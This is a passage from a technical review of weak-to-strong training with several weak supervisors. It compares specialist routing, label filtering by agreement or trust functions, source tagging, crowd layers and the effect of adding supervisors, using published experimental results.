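2. Bring in a set of specialists. For each example, take the student's answer ŷ and choose the specialist with the highest value of gᵢ(x) · pᵢ(ŷ | x). The shares gᵢ(x) can come from a classifier that recognises the type of example, or they can be equal. The new label is the chosen specialist's own answer, which may differ from ŷ.
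3. Train a local student for each specialist. Drop a label if it disagrees with the local student's prediction, or if the local student's prediction disagrees with that of the main student.
4. Retrain the main student on the remaining labels.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a larger set of narrower specialists.

The checks in step 3 are deliberately lenient. In the experiments, two models count as agreeing if the answer is among the top three classes. A common alternative is to drop a fixed proportion of examples, starting with those whose labels are furthest from the student's predictions, but this requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Liu and Alahi found that existing methods give very inaccurate estimates in weak-to-strong training because they assume that models or examples are independent.

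### Two photographs, one routed well and one badly

Suppose there are two specialists with equal shares, one for dog breeds and one for vehicles. A photograph shows a Norfolk terrier, and the student answers "Norwich terrier", a very similar breed. The vehicle specialist has no class for that breed, so it gives the student's answer a probability of zero. The dog specialist gives "Norwich terrier" 0.3 and "Norfolk terrier" 0.6. The student's answer therefore selects the dog specialist, whose label corrects the student. The label should pass the checks, since any model that splits its probability mainly between the two breeds will have both in its top three.

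Now suppose the photograph shows a dogsled with huskies in front of it, and the correct class is "dogsled", which belongs to the vehicle specialist. The student predicts "Siberian husky" and so selects the dog specialist, which cannot give the correct label and also labels the photograph "Siberian husky". The local student has learned only from the dog specialist's labels, so it probably predicts the same class. Both checks then pass, and retraining makes the student more confident in its mistake.

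The checks work better when the wrong specialist's errors follow no pattern that the local student could learn. If the student mistakes a teapot for a pug, the dog specialist might arbitrarily label it a greyhound, and the checks would then probably drop the label. A later round can also correct a bad assignment, because an improved student chooses again from all the specialists. However, the student has to improve despite having trained on the bad label.

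When the specialists have no classes in common and the student's answer is a single class, step 2 looks up which specialist covers that class, without assessing how good that specialist is. The specialist then decides the class within the broad category the student chose.

When specialists share the same classes, the choice favours the one that gives the student's answer the highest probability. Suppose the student labels a sketch of a violin "guitar". A specialist in sketches gives "guitar" 0.4 and "violin" 0.5, while a specialist in photographs gives "guitar" 0.3. The sketch specialist is chosen and supplies the right label. But if the photograph specialist had given "guitar" 0.9, it would have been chosen instead, and the student would have been trained on its own mistake. The same problem may explain why RAVEN did worse with a separate set of weights for every example. The problem also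 gets worse with more specialists, because at least one is likely to give a high probability to almost any guess.

### Results with AlexNet and DINOv2

Liu and Alahi first measured how the size of the capability gap affects ordinary training with one supervisor. They varied the gap by changing how long they trained the classifier on top of AlexNet's features, and PGR fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker. For the main experiments they chose a wide gap, training each AlexNet classifier for only one epoch. The student was DINOv2, a later version of the model that Jeon and colleagues used. In both models, they trained only a linear layer on top of the pretrained features. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

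Liu and Alahi divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes among the specialists, first using two specialists with 500 classes each, then four with 250 each, and finally eight with 125 each. They trained the student on 40,000 images and tested it on another 10,000.

An oracle that knew the true class and always picked the right specialist set an upper limit on the gain from specialisation. With the oracle, each doubling of the number of specialists raised label accuracy by more than 0.05, for a total of more than 0.15 over three doublings. When the student chose the specialist, the gain was about two-thirds as large, or roughly 0.10 over three doublings. The gains had not levelled off at eight specialists.

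With eight specialists and both consistency checks, the student's PGR was more than 15 percent higher than with the generalist alone, whether the labels were hard or soft. Liu and Alahi don't say whether they mean percentage points, though that is the natural reading. Removing doubtful labels helped in every configuration they tried.

The second dataset, DomainNet, contains the same kinds of object in six visual styles. Each specialist covered particular styles rather than particular classes. In the first round, one supervisor covered clip art, quick drawings and sketches, and another covered infographics, paintings and photographs. In the second round, six supervisors covered one style each. Compared with the generalist, PGR rose by 17 percent with hard labels and 14 percent with soft labels. Most of the benefit of moving from two to six specialists appeared only with the consistency checks.

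These supervisors differ in strength in an unusual way. Each of the eight ImageNet specialists can label at most one image in eight correctly, because it cannot output the other classes. The generalist almost certainly has the highest overall accuracy of any single supervisor, so its student also shows how well training on the best supervisor alone works. Co-supervised learning beat that student on both datasets.

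### Are the specialists better, or just choosing from fewer classes?

Specialist knowledge may explain less of the ImageNet result than it seems to. The AlexNet supervisors all share the same features and differ only in their linear layers. Eight linear layers with 125 outputs each have the same total number of weights as one layer with 1,000 outputs, and together they train on the same images, so specialisation added neither capacity nor data.

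Each specialist chooses from fewer answers than the generalist. Suppose that, for a photograph of a pug, the generalist gives "bagel" 0.35, "pug" 0.30 and "greyhound" 0.10. If we restrict its answers to dogs, its top answer becomes "pug", which is correct, even though it has learned nothing new about dogs. An oracle that picks the right specialist provides the same information. Some of the improvement could come from training each layer only to separate its own classes, but the oracle's hint probably accounts for much of it.

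When the student chooses which specialist labels an example, it uses its own knowledge of broad categories. A simple control would keep the generalist but restrict its answer to the group of classes containing the student's guess. If that raised PGR about as much as using the specialists does, the specialists would be unnecessary. Liu and Alahi do not report this control.

DomainNet provides better evidence that specialists help. Each of its supervisors can predict every class, so a smaller choice of answers cannot explain the gains. However, the six specialists together have six times as many weights as the generalist. An image's style is also easy to recognize, so a simple style classifier might have routed the images as well as the student did.

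The experiments also don't compare routing with equal weighting. A vote among the specialists would be meaningless on ImageNet, but on DomainNet one could average all six supervisors' probabilities, which is the natural alternative to routing. The closest evidence is the re-run by Jeon and colleagues under distribution shift, where co-supervised learning did no better than equal weighting with fewer supervisors. Liu and Alahi also didn't test language tasks, which they list as a limitation.

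### When the task already identifies the specialist

Choosing a supervisor is trivial when each task has a known supervisor. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) studied this case in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, using eight datasets that each stood for one capability, such as arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), planning, fact-checking or reasoning about time. For each capability, a weak model learned from true labels and then labelled new examples of the same task. One student trained on all eight sets of weak labels. All the models were from the Qwen1.5 family, and supervisors with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters were paired with students of 1.8, 4 and 7 billion, respectively. Within one experiment, the supervisors were the same size but had learned different tasks.

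On average, the student trained on labels from all eight supervisors outperformed them and did about as well as eight separate students that each learned one capability. Learning from several specialists at once therefore hardly hurt the student's performance, but it didn't make the student better at any one task than learning from a single specialist would have.

Two further tests support this. In the first, the researchers replaced the labels for GSM8K with labels from a smaller model, and in another run did the same for two reasoning datasets. The student's scores on the remaining tasks hardly changed. In the second, they removed those tasks from training, and the other scores again stayed about the same. In this arrangement, a specialist's labels affect only its own task. This limits the damage a bad specialist can do, but it also means that adding supervisors increases the range of what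 the student learns, not its accuracy on a given task.

Zhou and colleagues also had the trained student relabel the data and trained a second student on those labels, which did worse than the first. Mixing the student's labels with the weak ones gave better results than the student's labels alone, but the weak labels alone were best. They attribute this to overconfidence, since the student had also rejected some correct labels from its supervisors. This result matters for routing by the student's own predictions. Co-supervised learning avoids pure self-training because a specialist supplies the label, but it comes closer to it whenever the chosen specialist gives the same answer as the student.

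To fix this, they used the student to filter the labels instead. They trained a reward model, here a classifier that judges whether a label is worth learning from. The positive examples were answers on which supervisor and student agreed, and the negative examples were the student's answers where they disagreed. The student then trained in two stages, first on all the weak labels and then on those the reward model accepted. Skipping the first stage lowered scores.

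With 0.5-billion-parameter supervisors, PGR rose from about 30 to about 50 percent. It barely improved for the 7-billion-parameter student, which the researchers attribute to its labels already being highly accurate before any filtering. PGR stayed above 30 percent in larger pairs, up to a 32-billion-parameter model supervising a 72-billion-parameter one. Each task had only one supervisor throughout, so the gain came from using single supervisors better, not from combining them.

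### Choosing examples by agreement

Instead of asking which supervisor to trust on an example, one can ask which examples to trust at all. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, did this for a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning and not just the final answer. The questions came from biology. A typical one is whether suppressing one gene in a certain type of cell changes the activity of another. Checking every step would take experts far too long, so the researchers collected labels from six automatic sources:

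- Qwen3-32B judged whether each step was correct, under three different prompts.
- Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters, each continued the reasoning from the step several times. The step counted as correct if at least about half of the continuations reached the right final answer.

The training label was the majority vote. Chan and colleagues then gave each label two scores. Self-consensus is one minus the variance of the six votes, with "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. It is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.86 for five against one and 0.75 for an even split. Neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar reasoning steps, with similarity measured by a text-embedding model. In some versions, the neighbours also have to involve related genes. A disputed label can still get a high neighbourhood score if the sources usually agree on similar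 steps, but the score does not measure whether those steps have the same label as the disputed one.

Each step falls into one of four groups, depending on whether each of its two scores is high or low. The method selects chains of reasoning so that each group makes up about a quarter of the steps, rather than keeping only the high-scoring steps, because the student learns little from a set of easy, unanimous steps. A separate technique, masking, keeps all the chains but ignores the labels of chosen groups when computing the loss.

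The student was Qwen3-4B. To test it, a language model wrote eight answers to each question, the student scored the reasoning in each, and the highest-scoring answer counted. The following F1 scores, out of 100, are for a type of cell that was absent from the student's training data:

| Labels used to train the student | Chains of reasoning | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 351,000 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote of all sources | 351,000 | 64.0 |
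| Majority vote, balanced selection | 100,000 | about 64.5 |

Adding sources raised the score by two points on this cell type and by an average of 1.6 points over all four types. Selecting examples added only another half a point, but used less than a third of the data. Masking had a similar effect. Training only on steps with high self-consensus and high neighbourhood consensus used 62 percent of the step labels and reached a score of almost 64. Adding steps with low self-consensus but high neighbourhood consensus raised the score further, although those steps were poor training data by themselves.

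When a different language model wrote the answers, the full set did better, scoring 70.6 against 68.4 and 69.7 for two versions of the selected set. On another task, about the effects of genetic variants, the selected sets did better, scoring 88.9 and 89.1 against 87.4 for the full set. The full set gave no benefit there, since taking the language model's first answer without any scoring also gave 87.4. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the candidates was correct would have given 97.4, so even the selected sets got only a small part of the possible gain.

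DC-W2S is one of the few studies whose supervisors differ widely in size, but it is only loosely a weak-to-strong experiment. The 32-billion-parameter judge is eight times the size of the student, and all the sources had access to the true final answer when they labelled a step. The vote's two-point gain is over just one of the six sources, a single prompt to the judge, and the paper doesn't establish that this source was the strongest.

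### Filtering one supervisor's labels

Agreement between supervisors is only one possible sign that a label is right. *Trust Functions* looks for a different sign within a single supervisor and compares the result with agreement between two supervisors.

The trust function uses the supervisor's last-layer activation at the final token of its answer to estimate how likely a label is to be correct. It learns from a dataset with true labels, then scores the supervisor's answers on a dataset without them. For the main test, it learned from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and scored answers to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. The student trained only on the labels with the highest scores.

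The rival method kept the questions on which two independent supervisors gave the same answer. All the methods used the same number of training examples, equal to the number of labels the supervisor got right, up to 2,000. The table gives average accuracy on the five sets, in percent. The OLMo2 students learned from OLMo2-1B, which scored 43.1, and the Qwen3 students from Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 52.6.

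| Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Two supervisors agree | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
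| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The trust function beat agreement for every student, by 0.9 to 4.2 points. Agreement didn't reliably beat a random selection of labels. It helped the two larger OLMo2 students by up to two points, but made the three largest Qwen3 students about a point worse.

The paper reports "recovery", which is like PGR but measured from the untrained student instead of the supervisor. For Qwen3-14B, recovery is 75 percent with agreement and 101 percent with the trust function. The corresponding PGRs would be 0.94 and 1.00. The untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78, so it had closed most of the gap between supervisor and ceiling before training on any weak labels.

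Agreement is a fairly coarse filter when the supervisors are this weak. If two supervisors are each right on 52.6 percent of four-option questions, and their errors are independent and evenly spread, they are right on 79 percent of the questions they agree on. Shared errors would lower that figure. With the Qwen3 supervisor, about 98 percent of the labels the trust function selected were correct.

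But the comparison is unequal, because the trust function learned from roughly 100,000 questions with true labels and agreement used none. In chess, increasing the number of labelled examples from 1,000 to 50,000 raised the trust function's ROC AUC from 0.84 to 0.96. The trust function also has to be trained on a task similar to the one it is used for. When one trained on chess puzzles was applied to multiple-choice questions, its AUC was 0.56, little better than guessing.

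Some students did better than students trained on true labels. In chess, Qwen3-14B solved 44.1 percent of test puzzles after training on the trusted labels of a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, and 39.9 percent after training on the same number of true labels. Training on the trusted puzzles with true labels gave 43.6 percent, so the choice of puzzles accounted for 3.7 of the 4.2 points of advantage. The true-label baseline used puzzles that had not been selected this way, so its score is not a strict upper limit for the student.

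Filtering also made it more useful to pass labels up a chain of larger models. In chess, a chain that started from the same 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, with each student filtering its teacher's labels, ended with a 14-billion-parameter model at 48.2 percent. That was about four points above training the largest model directly on the first supervisor's filtered labels. Without the filter, the chain gained only one point, from 38.1 to 39.1. The filtered chain also beat training the largest model directly on filtered labels from a much stronger 8-billion-parameter supervisor, which gave 46.1. However, the trust functions along the chain must be trained on puzzles with true labels.

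These results are strong evidence that one well-filtered supervisor can beat a simple use of two, but they don't rule out a better way to use several. The agreement baseline uses the second supervisor only to discard examples, never to supply the right label where the first is wrong, which is the main reason to have specialists. One could instead train a trust function for each specialist and, on each example, use the label with the highest score. The trust functions would then act as the router does in an ordinary mixture of experts, trained on true labels from a related task. The paper leaves the use of several supervisors to future work.

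## Telling the student who produced each label

A router discards every label except the one it chooses. The alternative is to keep all the labels and add a tag to each training example naming the supervisor that labeled it. The student can then learn separately how each supervisor labels, and the experimenter can choose at test time which supervisor's answer the student should predict.

### How tagging works

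1. Give each supervisor a tag, such as "source A", and place it before the input of every example that supervisor labelled. A question with labels from three supervisors appears three times, with three different tags.
2. Train the student to predict the label from the input and the tag together.
3. At test time, place a tag before each new question and take the student's answer.

The tagged student learns p(y | x, s), the probability of label y given input x and source s. An untagged student trained on the same labels learns the average over sources:

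p(y | x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · p(y | x, s)

Here P(s | x) is the share of labels for inputs like x that come from source s. When M supervisors each label every example, each share is 1/M, and the untagged student's prediction is the implicit vote described earlier. If both students fit their data perfectly, averaging the tagged student's answers over all the tags gives the same prediction. The tagged student can therefore reproduce the vote, but its answers can also be used in other ways, for example by choosing one supervisor's tag or giving some tags more weight.

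### A perfect fit only imitates the supervisor

Training pushes p(y | x, s) towards the labels that supervisor s would give. If a student fits these labels perfectly and receives the best supervisor's tag, it makes exactly the mistakes that supervisor makes, so it cannot be more accurate than that supervisor.

In the earlier example, three independent supervisors are 80, 60 and 60 percent accurate on a two-class task. If the student fits their labels perfectly, it is 80 percent accurate when given the best supervisor's tag. A majority vote over its answers under the three tags is only 74.4 percent accurate, the same as the supervisors' own majority vote and a student trained without tags.

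The comparison changes if the student copies only some of the mistakes in its labels. If it copies half of them and answers every other example correctly, it scores 90 percent with the best tag and 80 percent with each of the others.

| Way of using the student | Copies every mistake | Copies half of the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Best supervisor's tag | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| No tags during training | 74.4 | 87.2 |
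| Vote over the three tagged answers | 74.4 | 92.8 |

The untagged figure assumes that the student copies half of the mistakes in the majority label. Voting after training does better here because the student corrects some of each supervisor's mistakes before the vote. In this example, the vote over tagged answers beats the best single tag whenever the student copies less than about 73 percent of the mistakes.

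The 92.8 is optimistic, since a single network produces all three answers and its remaining errors will probably overlap. It also doesn't justify using tags, because three separate students, each trained on one supervisor's labels, would give the same numbers, and the best supervisor's student would score 90 by itself. Tags need to offer a benefit that separate students don't.

The weaker supervisors' labels may help the student learn what the task is about, while the tags keep those supervisors' particular mistakes out of the answers the student gives when given the best supervisor's tag. This should help most when the best supervisor has labelled only a few examples.

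Another option is to use a tag that never appeared in training. If the tags state each supervisor's measured accuracy, one could train on "accuracy 60" and "accuracy 80" and then prompt the student with "accuracy 100". A student that had learned what the numbers mean might answer with its own best judgement. However, the training loss does not require this, and a new tag of random characters would carry no information about accuracy.

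Tags also matter less when mistakes are random. In the example above, if no feature of the input predicted the mistakes, the student could only learn that the right answer has a probability of 0.8 under one tag and 0.6 under the others. Its top choice would be right under all three. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and changed half of the labels to random wrong digits. Its test error rose only from 1.01 to 2.29 percent, and to 8.23 percent with 80 percent of the labels wrong. Tags are useful for mistakes that the student can learn to predict and that differ between supervisors.

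### The nearest test with real tags

A limited literature search found no experiment that trains a strong student on labels from weak models of different sizes, with each label tagged with the model that produced it. The search hardly covered 2025 and 2026, so such an experiment may exist. The closest experiment used the same procedure with teachers stronger than the student.

In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. GPT-4 wrote the replies in around 6,000 of them and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. A tag in the speakers' names identified which model had written the replies in each conversation. At test time, they always used the GPT-4 tag. They also tried giving GPT-3.5 conversations a tenth of the weight of GPT-4 conversations in the loss, with and without tags.

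The table gives win rates in percent. The opponent was an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and GPT-3.5 on the other two benchmarks.

| Training | AlpacaEval | MT-bench | Vicuna-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 conversations only | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| All conversations, no tags | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 | 52.7 |
| All, weighted, no tags | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 | 67.9 |
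| All, tags | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| All, tags and weights | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 | 77.3 |

Source tags alone raised the average by 21 points over untagged training, far more than weights alone did. Switching to the GPT-3.5 tag at test time made the model's answers substantially worse, so it had learned to distinguish the two sources.

The model trained only on GPT-4 conversations corresponds to the best-supervisor student, and the tagged model beat it by six points. That margin is uncertain because the paper reports an average of 64.5 for the GPT-4-only model, but the model's three scores average 67.9, so at least one number is wrong. The tagged model's lead also comes mostly from MT-bench, and it was behind on Vicuna-bench. It trained on more than ten times as many conversations, so some of its advantage could come from the amount of data. However, the extra conversations came from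 the weaker source, and without tags they lowered the average by 15 points. This is what we would expect if tags let a student learn from weaker sources without imitating them.

Tags may not work for weak-to-strong training, where the strong student has to do better than its best source. GPT-4 averaged 89.3 on these benchmarks, so the student in this experiment could improve a great deal just by imitating its best source more closely.

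### When the input reveals the source

A student trained without supervisor tags may be able to infer which supervisor produced a label. If supervisors label different kinds of examples, P(s | x), the probability that supervisor s labeled input x, changes with the input, and the student learns a different mixture of the supervisors' labels for each kind.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) placed each crowd worker's identifier before the questions that worker had written for language benchmarks. This raised the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI. A rise from 53.6 to 55.3 percent on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). But BERT could often identify the most productive workers from the text alone, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91 for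 the top five on CommonsenseQA.

These workers wrote the questions as well as the answers, and each test question came with the correct identifier. In weak-to-strong training, the experimenter would instead choose one tag for all the test questions. If the best supervisor had labelled only easy questions, the student would never have seen its tag on a hard one. Having every supervisor label the same questions, or assigning questions to supervisors at random, avoids this.

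### Separate outputs for each doctor

The student can have a separate output for each source instead of a tag in the input. Guan and colleagues did this for photographs of the retina, which doctors grade on a five-point scale for eye damage from diabetes. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4 percent of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7 percent of the time.

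The training set had 126,522 images, most graded by only a few doctors. One network produced 31 predictions for each image, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others together. The loss for each image included only the predictions for doctors who had graded that image. For the test set, three specialists discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

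A network trained on the doctors' average grades had an error rate of 23.83 percent. Giving the network a separate output for each of the 31 doctors and averaging the outputs lowered this to 21.86 percent. The researchers then froze the network and learned one weight per doctor, which lowered it to 20.58 percent. They learned the weights without true labels by having the outputs for doctors who hadn't graded a training image jointly predict the grades from those who had. Weights that varied from image to image gave no further gain.

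The first improvement is surprising, because averaging over sources should match untagged training when the fit is perfect. It may have occurred because few doctors graded each image. If a strict doctor grades one image and a lenient doctor grades a nearly identical one, the average grades differ for no reason visible in the images. Separate outputs let the network attribute the difference to the doctors. That advantage would disappear if every supervisor labelled every example, as in most of the experiments with several weak supervisors. Guan and colleagues also suggest that predicting each doctor's grade gives the network more information per image than predicting an average, which would still apply in that case.

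The experiment did not include a network trained on the best doctor's grades alone, so it can't show whether adding the other doctors' grades helped. The teachers were also human experts and the student was an image network, and there is no clear sense in which the student was stronger.

### Crowd layers

A crowd layer goes further and separates what the student believes from what it expects each supervisor to answer. Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, add the layer on top of a network's ordinary output during training and remove it afterwards. In the form that Ibrahim and colleagues give, the probability that supervisor m answers j is

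P(m answers j | x) = Σₖ Aₘ(j, k) · fₖ(x)

where fₖ(x) is the network's probability for class k, and Aₘ is the supervisor's error table from Dawid and Skene's model. The network learns these tables by ordinary gradient descent along with everything else. Rodrigues and Pereira use a less restricted version, which multiplies f by a matrix for each annotator and then converts the result to probabilities.

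Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and a supervisor is 80 percent accurate on both classes. The layer predicts that this supervisor answers "yes" with probability 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74. The network can therefore fit a supervisor's labels even when its own answers differ from some of them. At test time, the network gives its own answer instead of predicting a particular supervisor's, which is a principled way to go beyond imitating the supervisors.

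Like Dawid and Skene's model, the formula ignores differences between examples of the same class, which is unrealistic for weak models. If a small model misreads every question that contains a double negative, the table can record only its overall error rate. If most of the supervisors misread those questions, f will probably learn the same mistake. The network could also swap the meanings of two classes and fit the labels equally well, provided every table swapped them back. Rodrigues and Pereira initialize each table as the identity matrix, which steers training away from such solutions.

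They tested the layer on pictures of cats and dogs with five simulated annotators, whose accuracy ranged from chance to 90 percent. They also used LabelMe, a set of outdoor scenes in eight classes, with 1,000 training images labelled by online workers who were 69.2 percent accurate on average. The table gives the network's test accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Cats and dogs | LabelMe |
|---|---|---|
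| Majority vote | 71.4 | 76.7 |
| Labels from Dawid and Skene's method | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| One output per annotator, then a vote | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| One output per annotator, learned weights | 76.8 | 82.4 |
| Joint training with expectation maximisation | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Crowd layer | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| True labels | 84.9 | 90.0 |

Using the annotators' identities clearly beat the majority vote. On LabelMe, the crowd layer closed almost half the gap between training on the majority vote and training on true labels. On both datasets, its lead over expectation maximisation was smaller than the variation between runs.

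The cats-and-dogs test used annotators of different strength, but the best one was more accurate than a network trained on true labels, so no method could have beaten that annotator. The simulated mistakes were also random within each class, as the crowd layer assumes. A network trained only on the best annotator's labels might have done as well as the crowd layer, but Rodrigues and Pereira did not include one.

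### Learning from tags which statements to believe

A tag could also affect how much the student learns from an example, even if no tag appears at test time. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) gives evidence of this in language models.

They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases. The training data contained definitions linking aliases to people, and separate questions and answers about the aliases. For instance, a definition might link "xyz" to Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" might be "queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag, the reliable one, always matched the answers, and definitions with the other, unreliable tag never did.

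The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. A third had the reliable tag, a third the unreliable tag, and a third a tag the model had never seen. No questions indicated which definitions were true. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. Pythia-2.8B, the main model, answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, although it had fitted both kinds of definition equally well. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs. It became noticeable in Pythia models with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, which is encouraging for strong students. It weakened with larger training batches.

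The student can come to trust a source too much. In a variation on the first stage, the reliable tag was right for only 95 percent of the people it covered, and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95 percent. The model then absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones. The equivalent in weak-to-strong training would be a student that copies the best supervisor's occasional mistakes more readily because that supervisor is usually right.

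When asked directly which person an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had not seen before than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages. This inconsistency is a reason not to count on a student interpreting a new "expert" tag as intended.

The evidence available to the student also differs greatly. The questions and answers in the first stage effectively served as true labels that exposed the unreliable source. A strong student would need an equivalent, such as tagged labels on easy questions with known answers. Otherwise it could judge the supervisors only by what it already knows and by how often they agree.

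### The experiment that is missing

A direct test could use three supervisors of clearly different sizes from one model family, all labelling the same 5,000 questions. A larger model from the family would be the student. It would train on 15,000 tagged labels, with random strings as tags so that a model's name or size could not give away its strength. Several other training runs would show where any gain came from:

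| Training run | What it tests when compared with correct tags |
|---|---|
| Same labels, tags shuffled among the three labels for each question | Whether the link between tag and supervisor matters |
| Same labels, no tags | Whether tagging beats an implicit vote |
| Best supervisor's 5,000 labels, each used three times | Whether the weaker supervisors' labels add anything |
| Best supervisor's labels on 15,000 different questions | Whether more labels from the best supervisor would be a better use of effort |
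| Three separate students, followed by a vote | Whether sharing one student helps |

Every condition should use the same number of training steps and several random seeds. At test time, the experimenter would try each tag, the average over tags, a vote and an unseen tag, and compare the scores with those of the best supervisor and the combined supervisor. Repeating the runs with the auxiliary confidence loss would be worthwhile, because the gains from combining five supervisors in the SciQ experiments of Cui and colleagues depended on it.

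The most informative comparison is between the student using the best supervisor's tag and a student trained only on that supervisor's 5,000 labels. Both are trained to predict the same labels on the same questions, so a higher score for the tagged student would be evidence that the other supervisors' labels helped it. The experimenter should choose the tag with a label model or a small set of true labels, not the test answers, because picking the tag that scores highest on the test would exaggerate the benefit.

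## Whether more and more varied supervisors help

Adding supervisors usually changes their number, their average accuracy, and how much their errors overlap. Any of these changes could be why a student improves. For example, if the new supervisors are better than the old ones, using only the new ones might have worked as well as using all of them. In most published evidence on the benefits of more supervisors, at least two of these factors change together.

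### From three supervisors to five

On the SciQ science questions, Cui and colleagues' evidential student had an average PGR of 0.756 with three supervisors and 0.828 with five. But the two added supervisors, BLOOM-1B1 and TinyLlama, were the most accurate of the five, so the mean accuracy of the set also rose, from 70.0 to 71.2 percent.

Students also learned better from the new supervisors' labels. With the confidence loss, students trained on one supervisor at a time averaged 82.1 percent for the first three supervisors and 82.9 percent for all five. That average rose by 0.8 points and the evidential student improved by 1.6, so better supervisors could plausibly explain about half of the evidential student's gain. Without the confidence loss, both rose by about 1.2 points, so better supervisors could explain the whole gain.

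More accurate supervisors leave a smaller gap to recover, so if the student had stayed at 85.0 percent, its average PGR would have fallen to about 0.740. The improvement therefore did not come from the way Cui and colleagues compute PGR.

Slot filling is a better test of the number of supervisors alone, because the two added there were slightly less accurate on average than the first three (0.664 against 0.668). The evidential student's score rose by less than 0.01, with or without the confidence loss. That is about half the standard deviation between runs, so the gain could easily be chance, though it could also be a small real benefit.

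One could make a cleaner comparison with the same five supervisors by training a student on each of the ten possible sets of three and averaging the results. Every supervisor appears in six of the ten sets, so the average supervisor quality across the sets would exactly match that of the full five.

### Measuring the overlap of errors

The SciQ supervisors agreed on about 75 percent of the test examples, more than the 59 percent expected from independent errors. The lower figure is the chance that two independent supervisors, each with the mean accuracy of 71.2 percent, are both right or both wrong:

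0.712² + 0.288² = 0.507 + 0.083 = 0.59

The actual rate is 16 points higher. Dividing this excess by the largest excess possible gives the correlation between the errors of two equally accurate supervisors:

ρ = (0.75 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.39

A correlation of 0 between two supervisors' errors means the errors are independent, and 1 means they are identical. At 0.39, both supervisors are wrong on about 16 percent of examples, twice the 8 percent expected if their errors were independent.

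Correlation limits what extra supervisors can do. On an average example, 29 percent of these supervisors are wrong. If the share were 29 percent on every example, a vote would always be right. The vote fails because the share varies and sometimes passes one half. With M supervisors, the variance of the share is proportional to

ρ + (1 − ρ) / M

For ρ = 0.39, this is 1 with one supervisor, 0.59 with three and 0.51 with five, and it can never fall below 0.39. Three supervisors therefore achieve two-thirds of the reduction possible with an unlimited number, and five achieve four-fifths. Only supervisors whose errors are less correlated can lower that limit.

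### More supervisors for RAVEN

Jeon and colleagues tested RAVEN with different numbers of supervisors and found that the student kept improving as they added more, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The supervisors came from one pool and differed in seed and training settings, so adding more should not have changed their average quality much. This experiment therefore tests the effect of the number of supervisors better than the SciQ comparison does.

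More supervisors can still help even if none of their errors cancel out. RAVEN tends to put most of its weight on one supervisor, usually the best, and the best of seven is likely to be better than the best of three. If accuracies are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of seven 1.35 and the best of twenty 1.87. The table compares the expected rise in the best supervisor's accuracy with the student's actual rise, both in percentage points.

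| Dataset | Number of supervisors | Expected rise for the best supervisor | Actual rise for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 3 to 7 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 3 to 5 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| FMoW | 3 to 7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, no shift | 3 to 7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The gains are about the size one would expect if RAVEN were only choosing from a larger set of supervisors. This would also explain why the gains level off, since each added supervisor is less likely to be better than all the earlier ones. This comparison is rough, because a student does not necessarily gain a point for every point its best supervisor gains, and scores on the three shifted datasets vary by two to four points between runs.

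The runs also share more supervisors as the sets grow. To save computation, Jeon and colleagues used supervisors 1, 2 and 3 in run 1, supervisors 2, 3 and 4 in run 2, and so on. With sets of seven, neighbouring runs share six supervisors, so ten runs provide much less evidence than ten independent tests would.

### Different seeds, architectures and training data

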